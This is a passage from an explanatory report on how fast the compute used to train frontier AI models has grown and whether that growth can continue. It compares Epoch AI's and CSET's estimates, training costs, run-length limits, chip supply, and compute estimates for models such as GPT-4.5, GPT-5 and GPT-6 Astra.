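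A drawback of his filter is that each new record raises the threshold for all later models, so one extreme model can exclude many others from the sample. After AlphaGo Zero, a model needed at least 186 pfs-days to be included.

Epoch AI had earlier selected large models by how far they stood above the average for their time. Its 2024 study instead used a running list of the ten largest models. One extreme model takes only one of the ten places, so it has much less influence on which other models get in. On the 2024 data, the older rule gives growth of 3.7× a year from 2010 to May 2024, and the running top ten gives 5.3× over the same period.

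Epoch AI then compared several curves. Simple exponential growth is the usual straight-line fit, log₁₀ C = a + b × t. The alternatives change it:

- A kinked exponential adds c × (t − t₀) after a break date t₀, so the slope changes but the line stays connected.
- A broken exponential also adds a jump d at t₀, so the line can move up or down at once.
- Hyperbolic growth has a rate that itself keeps rising.

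More parameters always fit the data at least as well, so a comparison needs a penalty for them. Epoch AI used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = k × ln(n) − 2 × ln(L)

Here k is the number of fitted parameters, n is the number of models, and L is the probability of the data under the fitted curve. A lower score is better. Epoch AI estimated the break date from the data, requiring at least ten models on each side, and repeated the comparison on 1,000 random resamples.

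For the frontier models, both curves with a break fit better than the simple exponential in every resample. Hyperbolic growth fit worst, so the frontier data show no sign that the growth rate keeps rising. The table gives the recent growth rate for each curve, with its BIC in brackets. BICs are comparable only within a column because the two columns use different data.

| Curve | With the two AlphaGo programs | Without them |
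|---|---|---|
| Simple exponential | 5.3× a year (239) | 5.3× a year (222) |
| Kinked exponential | 3.3× a year (201) | 4.2× a year (202) |
| Broken exponential, with a jump | 4.4× a year (195) | 4.8× a year (203) |

Epoch AI prefers the kinked curve fitted without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, in which growth slows to 4.2× a year (90% interval 3.6× to 4.9×) in about January 2018. The break could have come at any time between late 2016 and mid-2019. Epoch AI left out the two Go programs because most of their training compute went into simulating games to produce data, which is unlike how developers train most current models.

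That argument is reasonable, but leaving the programs out also changes the answer. With them included, Epoch AI's text gives a recent growth rate of 3.3× a year, which means a doubling every seven months instead of every 5.8. The broken curve, however, scores better on the same data and gives 4.4× a year. All these versions support a slowdown, but the exact rate after it varies between them, as Epoch AI acknowledges.

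The kink also improves predictions less than the BIC scores suggest. In another test, Epoch AI fitted each curve to nine-tenths of the models and used it to predict the rest. With the Go programs excluded, the average squared error was 0.51 for the kinked curve and 0.53 for the simple exponential.

The slowdown appears only at the frontier. Epoch AI had compute estimates for 333 notable models from 2010 to May 2024, up from 98 in the 2022 paper. Compute in this wider group grew by 4.1× a year, and none of the alternative curves fit reliably better than steady exponential growth. The estimate for models released after February 2022 is 4.4× a year, but its 90% interval is 1.5× to 11.8×, so two years of data alone give only a very imprecise rate.

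Epoch AI suggests a reason why growth slowed at the frontier but not elsewhere. Between 2010 and 2018, most experiments were small compared with the hardware already available, so researchers could scale up quickly by combining more GPUs. To go beyond roughly 10^22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which take time to build. This fits the infrastructure problems that Sevilla and colleagues describe. Epoch AI is not confident in the explanation, and nobody has tested it directly.

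Growth in training compute slowed in a similar way for language models, but later. The compute used to train notable language models has grown 9.5× a year since the transformer came out in June 2017. For the ten largest, growth slowed to about 5× a year in mid-2020, when GPT-3 had brought them level with the largest models of any kind. Fast growth by a group that starts far behind can look like a new trend when it is mostly catching up.

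Choosing a single family of models gives even faster rates. Training compute for OpenAI's five flagship GPT models grew by 10.9× a year, with an interval from 4× to 63×, which is very close to the 2018 trend. Across all of each company's leading models, it grew by 5.3× a year at OpenAI, 4.9× at Google DeepMind and 7.1× at Meta.

The next table puts the studies into the same units. Lohn's 2023 report is missing because it gives no rate.

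| Study | Models | Years | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyzhov | OpenAI's chart plus 7 newer models; compares records | 2018–2020 | more than 24 months |
| Heim | 57, from 1957 on | 2012–2021 | 6.2 months |
| Lohn and Musser | AlexNet to GPT-3 | 2012–2020 | 3.4 months claimed, 4.8 implied |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 72 regular-scale | 2010–2022 | 5.7 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 16 large-scale | 2015–2022 | 9.9 months |
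| Epoch AI | 333 notable | 2010–2024 | 5.9 months |
| Epoch AI | Running top ten, without the Go programs | 2018–2024 | 5.8 months |

Heim, Sevilla and colleagues, and Epoch AI all used versions of the same dataset, so their agreement on a doubling time of about six months is weaker evidence than it seems. An error in how the dataset's compilers choose models or estimate compute would affect all their estimates.

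### Extrapolating from GPT-3

Epoch AI also checked whether its growth rates could have predicted the largest models of 2023. It started from GPT-3 (3 × 10^23 FLOP, May 2020) and applied constant growth up to the release dates of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, Google's largest language model at the time. The last row uses OpenAI's 2018 rate for comparison.

| Growth rate | GPT-4, March 2023 | Gemini Ultra, December 2023 |
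|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate of actual compute | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 4× a year | 1 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 |
| 5× a year | 3 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 |
| 11.5× a year (doubling every 3.4 months) | 3 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^27 |

Extrapolating at Epoch AI's rates gives the training compute of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra to within a factor of two. OpenAI's rate gives a figure about 15 times too high for GPT-4 and more than 30 times too high for Gemini Ultra.

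Epoch AI had fitted its rates to data that included the two models it was predicting, so this was not a true forecast. It then refitted the rates using only models from before GPT-3. In that data, compute grew by 3.2× a year for notable models and 6.9× a year for frontier models. Those rates put GPT-4 between 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP. The actual figure is inside that range, but the top is almost nine times the bottom. Someone who had to choose a single rate in 2020 could easily have been wrong about GPT-4's compute by a factor of three.

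The starting point is just as important. Extrapolating 4× annual growth from AlphaGo Zero instead of GPT-3 gives about 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the largest model of March 2023, roughly 15 times too high. The compute figures for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra are also estimates, but an error of two or three times would not be enough to reconcile them with the 3.4-month doubling trend.

### CSET's forecast for 2026

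Lohn and Musser estimated what the old trend would cost to show that it had to end. They calculated that a Google TPU running at its advertised peak speed would take 57 hours and cost about $450 for one pfs-day of training. Training GPT-3 would have cost $1.65 million at that price, though they thought $4.6 million was more realistic because chips don't always run at peak speed. Their trend line reached just over a million pfs-days at the end of 2021, which would cost more than $450 million at the peak-speed price.

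From there the cost would double every 3.4 months. It would match the cost of the National Ignition Facility, a $3.5 billion US fusion laboratory, by October 2022, and that of the $13 billion search for the Higgs boson by May 2023. It would pass the Apollo programme's yearly spending, scaled to today's economy, in October 2024, and the whole of US GDP in June 2026. Cheaper chips would not delay this much. The cost would pass GDP in November 2026 if the compute a dollar buys doubled every four years, and in May 2027 if it doubled every two years.

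They made a similar calculation for chip supply, estimating that about 35 million AI chips went into data centres each year. They found that by December 2025 a single model on the trend line would need all of those chips for three years. Their chip estimate was probably too high, because they assumed that data centres accounted for the same share of Nvidia's unit sales as of its revenue, but data-centre chips cost more than most others. Even a tenfold error would move the date by only a year.

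Lohn and Musser used this absurd result to argue that the trend would break within two or three years at most, and might already have broken. They were right that it would break. June 2026 has passed, and no training run has cost anything like US GDP. If the trend had continued from the end of 2021, it would have reached about 6 billion pfs-days, or 5 × 10^29 FLOP, by July 2025. The largest known run, from that month, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a thousand times less.

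Lohn and Musser also had evidence in 2022 that growth was already slowing. Nvidia engineers had estimated that a model with a trillion parameters would take 42,000 pfs-days to train. Lohn and Musser calculated that even if someone had released such a model in October 2021, it would have been a year behind the trend line. GPT-3 had been eight months behind. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that the doubling had continued almost uninterrupted. Epoch AI's analysis dates the slowdown to about 2018.

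They were less successful at predicting what would come next. They expected researchers to rely more on better algorithms and on adapting existing models to particular uses, and suggested that GPT-4 was late because OpenAI had turned to products such as its code-writing model Codex. Scaling continued anyway, at a rate the industry could afford. The largest known training run of July 2025 used about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3, a level the old trend would have reached in about September 2022, nearly three years earlier.

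Lohn and Musser thought the need to split large models across chips was arguably the main barrier to further scaling, but it turned out to matter less than they expected. The largest models no longer fit on a single chip. Each copy of Megatron-Turing NLG, a 530-billion-parameter model from Nvidia and Microsoft, was spread over 280 GPUs, and the traffic between them slowed training. But developers found that they could use more compute without many more parameters. By 2023, Lohn noted that Google's Chinchilla, with only 70 billion parameters and more training data, had outperformed larger models, and that the best models often had fewer parameters than older ones.

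Their estimate for GPT-4 shows the same thing. They assumed a model with 17.5 trillion parameters, a hundred times as many as GPT-3, and calculated that training it would take at least 450,000 pfs-days and cost about $200 million. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 230,000 pfs-days, and Lohn's 2023 report gives OpenAI's own figure for the cost as $100 million, so both are within about a factor of two of the 2022 calculation. The parameter count was much too high. In 2023 Lohn estimated that a single network with GPT-4's budget would have about 370 to 520 billion parameters.

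The argument from cost still applies to the slower trend, over a longer period. Lohn and Musser put the cost of GPT-3 at $1.65 million and assume a constant price for compute. On those figures, if compute doubled every six months from GPT-3, the cost of the largest run would pass US GDP in about 2032 instead of 2026. If the price of compute instead halved every two years, that would happen in about 2036.

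## How fast is training compute growing today, and can it continue?

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about 5× a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* page, updated in November 2026. The 90% interval is 4× to 6× a year, or a doubling every 4.6 to 6 months. Over five years, compute would grow about 1,000-fold at the low end and 7,800-fold at the high end.

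The trend covers language models that were among the five largest by training compute when they were released, a narrower group than the top ten in the 2024 study. The group is small, and Epoch AI's related analysis of how long training runs last used training times for 38 such models released since 2020.

### The largest known runs

The table lists a few models that show how much the record for training compute has grown. It omits two smaller records from 2021 and 2022, Megatron-Turing NLG and Google's PaLM.

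| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 64× |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | December 2023 | 5 × 10^25 | 2.5× |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 9× |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 1.1× |

From GPT-3 to Grok 4, training compute grew 4.2× a year. This is near the bottom of Epoch AI's interval, partly because GPT-3 was unusually large for a language model in 2020. Epoch AI considers its Grok 3 estimate fairly precise because xAI, which develops Grok, has published a lot about its chips and training time. The Grok 4 estimate is less certain because Epoch AI scaled it up from Grok 3 using public statements that it describes as often vague.

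In 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. If the compute used in the largest run had kept growing 5× a year, it would have reached about 3 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026, six times Grok 4's total. Either the largest runs have grown more slowly since mid-2025, or companies have trained bigger models without disclosing enough to estimate their compute. Epoch AI acknowledges in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that data on closed models are limited after early 2025, so the 5× rate is better established for 2020 to 2025 than for the past year.

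OpenAI's releases are evidence of a real pause, at least for a while. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less compute for pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, than GPT-4.5 had six months earlier. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a 2025 article in the AI news outlet Transformer, Epoch AI's Josh You explained why OpenAI might have held back. He estimated that it had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 and probably more. OpenAI would have had to use around half its chips for three months, which he called "pretty irresponsible" for a company that also needed them for experiments and for serving users. Meanwhile, researchers had found that extra training in step-by-step reasoning, after pretraining, brought similar gains for much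 less compute.

Josh You did not expect a new pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027. Earlier GPT models had each used roughly 100 times as much compute as the last. Continuing that pattern with a release every two years would require compute to grow tenfold each year, which he thought unrealistic. A release every three years would require nearly fivefold annual growth, which he thought might be feasible.

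### More chips, longer runs and better chips

Epoch AI split the growth among three factors of the hardware estimate: the number of chips, the training time and the speed of each chip. It fitted a separate trend to each factor using models since 2018 that were among the ten largest at release.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of total growth |
|---|---|---|---|
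| More chips | 1.69× | 1.50× to 1.91× | about 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53× | 1.37× to 1.71× | about 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 1.36× to 1.48× | about 27% |

Yearly growth factors multiply, so their logarithms add, and each factor's share of the growth is its logarithm divided by the sum of all three logarithms. For the number of chips, this is 0.228 / (0.228 + 0.185 + 0.149) ≈ 0.41.

The growth rates of the three factors multiply to 3.65× a year, while training compute grew 4.17× a year (3.74× to 4.62×). The difference would compound to a factor of about two over five years. It arises because developers often publish only some of the details, so each trend is based on a different set of models. When Epoch AI took only the models with all three numbers, multiplied the numbers for each model, and fitted a trend to the products, it got 4.27× a year, which is statistically indistinguishable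 from the direct estimate.

It is uncertain which of the first two sources contributes more, because their ranges overlap. Among the five largest models at each date, the number of chips accounts for a larger share, 48%. Utilisation grew about 1.1× a year in the 22 models with data, which may account for 7% of the growth (interval 0–12%).

### What the runs cost

Because a dollar buys more computation each year, the cost of the largest runs has grown more slowly than their compute. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated the costs of 45 models that were among the ten largest when they came out, from late 2015 to the end of 2023. They charged each run for the value that its hardware lost during training, and added the energy:

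cost ≈ hardware value at the start × depreciation rate × training chip-hours + energy

Cottier and colleagues assumed that hardware loses about 28% of its value a year as better chips come out. By this measure, training costs grew 2.4× a year (95% interval 2.0× to 3.1×). GPT-4 was the most expensive run, at $40 million, though buying all its hardware would have cost about $800 million. They think their individual estimates are within a factor of three or four of the true cost for models trained on GPUs, and within a factor of five for those trained on Google's TPUs.

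They estimate that AlphaGo Zero cost $600,000 to train, far below the $10 million to $35 million that outside analysts had suggested. It was still the most expensive run of its time, but a cost that low is a poor explanation for why the compute record barely moved over the next three years.

The growth rate in costs depends on the method and the sample:

- It is 2.6× a year at cloud rental prices, which also make each run about twice as expensive on average.
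- It is 2.9× a year without the models trained on TPUs. Google doesn't sell these chips, so Cottier and colleagues had to estimate what they cost to make.
- *Trends in AI* now gives 3.5× a year for frontier training costs.

The 2.4× and 3.5× estimates probably differ mostly because they include different models. Cost growth roughly equals compute growth divided by growth in performance per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has risen 1.49× a year since 2023, and the depreciation rate in the 2024 paper implies 1.38×. Compute for the largest language models grows 5× a year, which implies cost growth of 3.4× to 3.6×. Compute for frontier models of all kinds grows 4.17× a year, which implies cost growth of 2.8× to 3.0×, close to the 2.9× that Cottier and colleagues found without TPUs. Including the cheap TPU runs lowers their estimate to 2.4×.

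Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million, based on 246 million hours of H100 time at about $2 an hour. That is 12 times the estimate for GPT-4, which was released 28 months earlier, and implies growth of 2.9× a year. Cottier and colleagues forecast that the largest run would cost more than $1 billion by 2027, just over twice the estimate for Grok 4.

These figures cover only the final training run. Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model, including experiments and failed attempts, takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as the final run alone. For the four models they studied in detail, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the total development cost.

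### How long a run can last

Longer runs can't contribute to growth forever. Epoch AI estimates that frontier language models have trained for 1.4× longer each year since 2020 (90% interval 1.3× to 1.5×), and argues that runs longer than about nine months are wasteful. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so at some point a developer would gain more by starting later with better ones.

A simple calculation shows where that point is. Suppose a developer needs a model at time T, starts training at time s, and can't change the chips or the algorithms after that. If both together improve at a continuous rate g, then the useful work done by the deadline is proportional to

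e^(g × s) × (T − s)

If a training run must end by time T, starting it at time s yields the most effective compute when the run length, T − s, equals 1/g, where g is the combined continuous growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and hardware performance per dollar. Epoch AI's central estimates are that algorithms improve 3× a year and hardware performance per dollar 1.35×. So g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40, and 1/g is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's result. At this rate, effective compute per dollar improves by about 12% a month. For a run longer than 8.6 months, a month is less than 12% of the training time, so the developer gains more by waiting than it loses.

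On the current trend, training runs will reach this length limit in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Most of the uncertainty is about how fast algorithms are improving, which may be anywhere from 2× to 6× a year. The limit could be anywhere from 6.1 to 14.2 months.

If training runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, compute growth for the largest language models would fall from 5× to about 3.6× a year, and the doubling time would rise from 5.2 to 6.5 months. Companies could make up the difference by using more chips, either by building clusters faster or by splitting a run across several sites.

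### Data centres and chip plants

Larger orders of chips take longer to fill. A company can reserve a thousand chips from a cloud provider within days, but new data centres and chip plants take years to build. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 how the delay depends on the size of the investment.

| What the company needs | Compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented GPUs | under $30 million | almost none |
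| GPUs of its own | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Major upgrades to an existing chip plant | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new cutting-edge chip plant | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

From these figures, Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time, although elsewhere in the same essay it uses eight months and says that four is plausible. Because returns are uncertain, investors are unlikely to fund a thousandfold expansion all at once. They might instead fund a tenfold step, see what the resulting models earn, and then decide on the next, so longer lead times would delay each decision. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute at the time, growing about 2.2× a year. At that rate, it would reach a trillion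 dollars around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this until around 2035.

Companies can shorten the wait. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, and a company can apply for permits before it has the money to build. Epoch AI also acknowledged that better benchmarks might let investors judge a model's value before it earns anything, but still expected a slowdown.

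Construction has since gone faster than the essay forecast in at least one case. The essay gave late 2029 or 2030 as the opening date for Meta's Hyperion site in the US. Epoch AI now expects Hyperion to have the computing power of 3.7 million H100 chips by January 2028, though plans can slip. Epoch AI also finds that companies can build a gigawatt-scale data centre in about 2.1 years.

The computing power of the largest data centre is still growing more slowly than the compute used in the largest training runs did. Epoch AI found that the record for computing power in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3× a year. The current record holder, the second Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee, has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would match its peak speed.

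### The supply of new chips

The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about 6× in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, but has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, half the rate of frontier training runs. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, though they are not statistically significant and may reflect the wait for Nvidia's next generation of chips. However, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the total computing power of Google's TPUs shipped through the chip company Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

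The 2.5× rate is about what one would expect from trends in spending and prices. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies has been growing about 70% a year, and each dollar buys 49% more performance than a year earlier. Together these give growth of 1.7 × 1.49 ≈ 2.5× a year.

The world's supply of AI chips is not an immediate limit on any single training run. Epoch AI estimates that the equivalent of about 16 million H100s was in operation at the end of 2025. Training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, which those chips could have done in about 15 hours, or less than 0.2% of a year's capacity. If the largest run grew 5× a year and supply grew 2.5×, the run's share of capacity would double every year and reach 100% in about nine years. Companies will run into other limits long before that, because they need most of their chips for experiments and for answering users.

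### How labs outgrow the supply

A company's compute can grow faster than the world's as long as its share of the total keeps rising. OpenAI is the clearest example because it has published the power capacity of the data centres it uses. From those figures, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. This is a 17-fold increase in two years, or about 4× a year, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025.

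At the end of 2025, the largest AI labs could still grow by taking a larger share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's median estimates for the five best-equipped labs add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, about 38% of the world's operating capacity. The rest runs smaller language models, recommendation systems and other kinds of AI. The estimates have wide intervals, especially for Google DeepMind (1.0 to 2.5 million) and Meta's AI lab (0.6 to 1.6 million), because outsiders can't tell how Google and Meta divide their chips among AI research, advertising and cloud customers.

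How long this can last depends on the difference between the two growth rates. Epoch AI supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world's total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year, passing 40% after two and a half years and reaching about 80% within five. After that, their compute could grow no faster than the world's. With four or five labs growing this quickly, the spare capacity would run out sooner.

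A lab can also use more of its own compute for its largest run. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and development and serving users. Most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. In a 2025 essay on lead times, Epoch AI thought that companies could keep training runs growing 5× a year for another one or two years by giving training a larger share of their compute, even if their total compute grew more slowly. xAI trained the largest known model even though it had the least compute of the five labs at the end of 2025, about 615,000 H100-equivalents.

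### Forecasts of a slowdown

In most forecasts, the limit on growth is money. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that the world is spending close to $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centres in 2026, almost 1% of the world economy. Once the leading labs use most of the world's compute, keeping their growth at 4× a year would require spending to more than double every year, even with cheaper chips. Spending of $1 trillion in 2027 would have to exceed $4 trillion in 2029, which Epoch AI thinks is possible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle are paying for most of the expansion, and according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, their combined capital spending was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

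*Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 post on an online forum, estimates how fast training compute would grow if spending stopped rising. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 chips with a combined 7.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The site that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, was due to reach about 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP/s in 2026, some 150 times as much, or growth of about 3.5× a year. By the post's figures, the cost of such systems rises 2.35× a year, to about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. The author thinks the 2030 figure is out of reach unless AI has become far more useful by then. Once spending stops rising, compute would grow only as chips get cheaper, by about 1.4× a year. It would then double every two years, as it did before 2012. At that pace, repeating the roughly 2,000-fold increase projected for 2022 to 2028 would take another 22 years.

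One reader of the post replied that this exaggerates the slowdown. The reader argued that chip factories would keep expanding and chips would keep improving, so growth might settle at about 1.56× a year, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take about 17 years. In response to a related point, that Nvidia would have to cut its profit margins, the author estimated that the cut would bring the date forward by less than three years. They disagree mainly about how slow growth will be after spending levels off, but both expect it to be much slower than now.

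The case against an early slowdown is based on demand. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute that year, three times as much as in 2025. If revenue keeps growing like this, companies could pay for several more years of expansion. Epoch AI's publications disagree. *Trends in AI* says that growth trends in compute, cost and power "appear set to continue through 2030", while the essays on lead times and on labs' share of compute both predict an earlier slowdown. Both essays still predict continued progress, because companies can keep adding chips on a flat budget.

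Planned data centres give a rough idea of what is physically possible. At 40% utilisation, the rate that *Slowdown After 2028* assumes, the 1.5 million H100-equivalents at the second Colossus site could perform about 5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. Extending the 5× trend from Grok 4 gives 4 × 10^27 FLOP for November 2026, so one company using the whole site could just keep up with the trend. By January 2028 the trend reaches about 3 × 10^28 FLOP. Hyperion would need more than seven months to perform that much, which is close to the longest run that Epoch AI considers worthwhile. To train faster, a company would have to spread the run over several sites.

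## What do the estimates miss or get wrong?

Developers of leading AI models now rarely publish how many parameters, how much training data or how many chips they used. Outsiders have to infer training compute from indirect evidence, and their estimates for the least documented models can be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Even an exact figure would cover only the final training run, which accounts for a minority of companies' spending on research compute.

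### Estimating an undisclosed model

When a developer publishes too little to count a model's operations or multiply chips by time, Epoch AI looks for other evidence. The table gives one example of each kind of evidence. The AI company Anthropic makes the Claude models.

| Evidence | Model | What Epoch AI had to go on | Estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports about hardware | GPT-4 | Second-hand reports that allow a rough guess at the chips and the training time | 2 × 10^25 |
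| Cost | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Comments from Anthropic that training cost a few tens of millions of dollars | 3.4 × 10^25 |
| Benchmark scores | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Its results on standard tests | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| Similar models | Claude Opus 4 | Estimates for Anthropic's smaller models | 1.5 × 10^26 |

To estimate a model's undisclosed training compute from its benchmark scores, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each benchmark, using models whose compute is known. It finds the compute at which each curve reaches the model's score, then combines the results from many benchmarks. This assumes that the developer's methods are about as efficient as those of the models behind the curve. A company that gets the same score from half the compute will appear to have used twice as much as it did. To limit this error, Epoch AI fits the curve only to models of similar efficiency.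 It also advises researchers to leave these estimates out of any study of how compute affects benchmark scores, because the estimates already assume that relationship.

Anthropic's comments about cost provide a check on the Claude 3.5 Sonnet figure. Epoch AI quotes Amodei, who by then ran Anthropic, as saying that the model cost "a few $10M's to train". At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, $30 million pays for about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and $50 million for about 3.6 × 10^25. These cost-based estimates agree with the figure to within a factor of two, though "a few" is too vague for a strict test. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI turned a similar comment into a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, which spans a factor of nine.

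Prices are weaker evidence of training compute. In *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on that model, Lockwood points out that OpenAI charged 15 times as much for its input tokens as for those of GPT-4o, an earlier model, and 10 times as much for its output tokens. He thinks this probably reflects GPT-4.5's size. But companies set prices for many reasons, and a model's size does not determine how long it trained.

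Epoch AI's confidence grades depend on how much its researchers had to assume. An entry is "confident" (within a factor of 3) if the developer reported the compute, or if researchers had to guess only the utilisation and it falls within the usual range of 30% to 50%. If something else is also unclear, such as an unreported number format, the entry can be "likely" (within a factor of 10). If researchers had to guess both the hardware and the training time, it is usually "speculative" (within a factor of 31). Each grade reflects the least certain of three figures (training compute, parameters and dataset size), so a "speculative" model may have a fairly good compute estimate.

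When compute grows 5× a year, an error of a factor of 3 is equivalent to misdating a model by about eight months, and an error of a factor of 31 is equivalent to misdating it by just over two years.

### A worked estimate for GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. To estimate what the final training run cost, Epoch AI used the low and high values below, which are its 10th and 90th percentiles. The last column gives the geometric mean of the two.

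| Input | Low | High | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 chips | 40,000 | 100,000 | 63,200 |
| Days of training | 90 | 165 | 122 |
| Price per H100-hour | $1.50 | $3.00 | $2.12 |

The middle values give 63,200 × 122 × 24 ≈ 185 million H100-hours, which would cost about $390 million. Epoch AI went straight from chip-hours to dollars because it knew more about the cluster and the duration than about the FLOP total. Getting from chip-hours to FLOP also requires a guess at utilisation. Taking 39%, the middle of the usual range, gives:

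1.85 × 10^8 hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.39 ≈ 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP

If cluster size, duration and utilisation vary independently, and the 10th and 90th percentiles for utilisation are 30% and 50%, the total has an 80% chance of being between about 1.4 × 10^26 and 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP. More than half of that uncertainty comes from cluster size.

Epoch AI's database has a higher figure of 10^26.6, or about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, according to *Power & grid demand*, a web page that displays the data. This is near the top of the range. One reason to expect a high value is that the evidence for the cluster size covers only one Microsoft site, in Goodyear, Arizona, which Epoch AI studied in satellite images. Lockwood quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that the necessary compute "was not available as part of one cluster" and that OpenAI had to train across several.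 An estimate for one site could therefore miss some of the chips.

### Why GPT-5 probably used less

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 was the first GPT model to use less training compute than its immediate predecessor. *Power & grid demand* lists GPT-5 at about 6 × 10^25 FLOP (10^25.8), a sixth of the figure for GPT-4.5. Errors of a factor of three in opposite directions would be enough to close that gap, but Epoch AI still considers it very likely that GPT-5 used less.

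The explanation involves post-training, the stages after pretraining in which developers train a model to be more useful. Until recently, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to scale up the reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason step by step. After that, tripling post-training compute improved performance at least as much as tripling pretraining compute, and a developer could reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute.

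Epoch AI illustrates this with round numbers. A developer that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could match the result by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training. The tenfold saving on pretraining is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies by benchmark. The $200 million is also illustrative. In a footnote to the same article, Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 cost slightly less than Grok 4, which cost about $500 million.

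This shows how OpenAI could use less compute, but not why it didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time. Larger models run more slowly in the practice tasks used for reinforcement learning, so each experiment takes more time and compute. OpenAI also needed more high-quality training data. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were ahead at coding, and many people had expected a GPT-5 as early as November 2023. These are an outsider's guesses about OpenAI's motives, though they fit Josh You's account of its limited chip supply.

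Epoch AI expected the decline to be temporary. By one estimate it cites, developers could scale post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training would grow from 1% of pretraining compute to match it in eight months, after which tripling post-training would take about as much compute as tripling the whole run. Epoch AI therefore thought that such fast growth could not last much more than a year, and that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. It acknowledged that a shortage of pretraining data or good practice tasks could prevent this.

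### GPT-6 Astra and the gaps in the trend

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began rolling out in September 2026, appears to have no public FLOP estimate. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) quotes Brockman as saying that it was OpenAI's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs. At one point the article describes the hardware as about 100,000 server racks, but that must be a mistake. At 72 GPUs per rack, that would be 7.2 million GPUs, with more compute than the five best-equipped labs had combined at the end of 2025.

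These reports allow a rough calculation. The Blackwell GPUs Nvidia supplied each have a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s in the 16-bit format. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 of them would pass the database's figure for GPT-4.5 in about 46 days and reach 8.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. Epoch AI's expectation was therefore probably right, unless the run was short. But the 100-day total would be less than a third of what the 5× trend from Grok 4 implies for September 2026. Because the length of the run is unknown, the actual total could be several times higher or lower.

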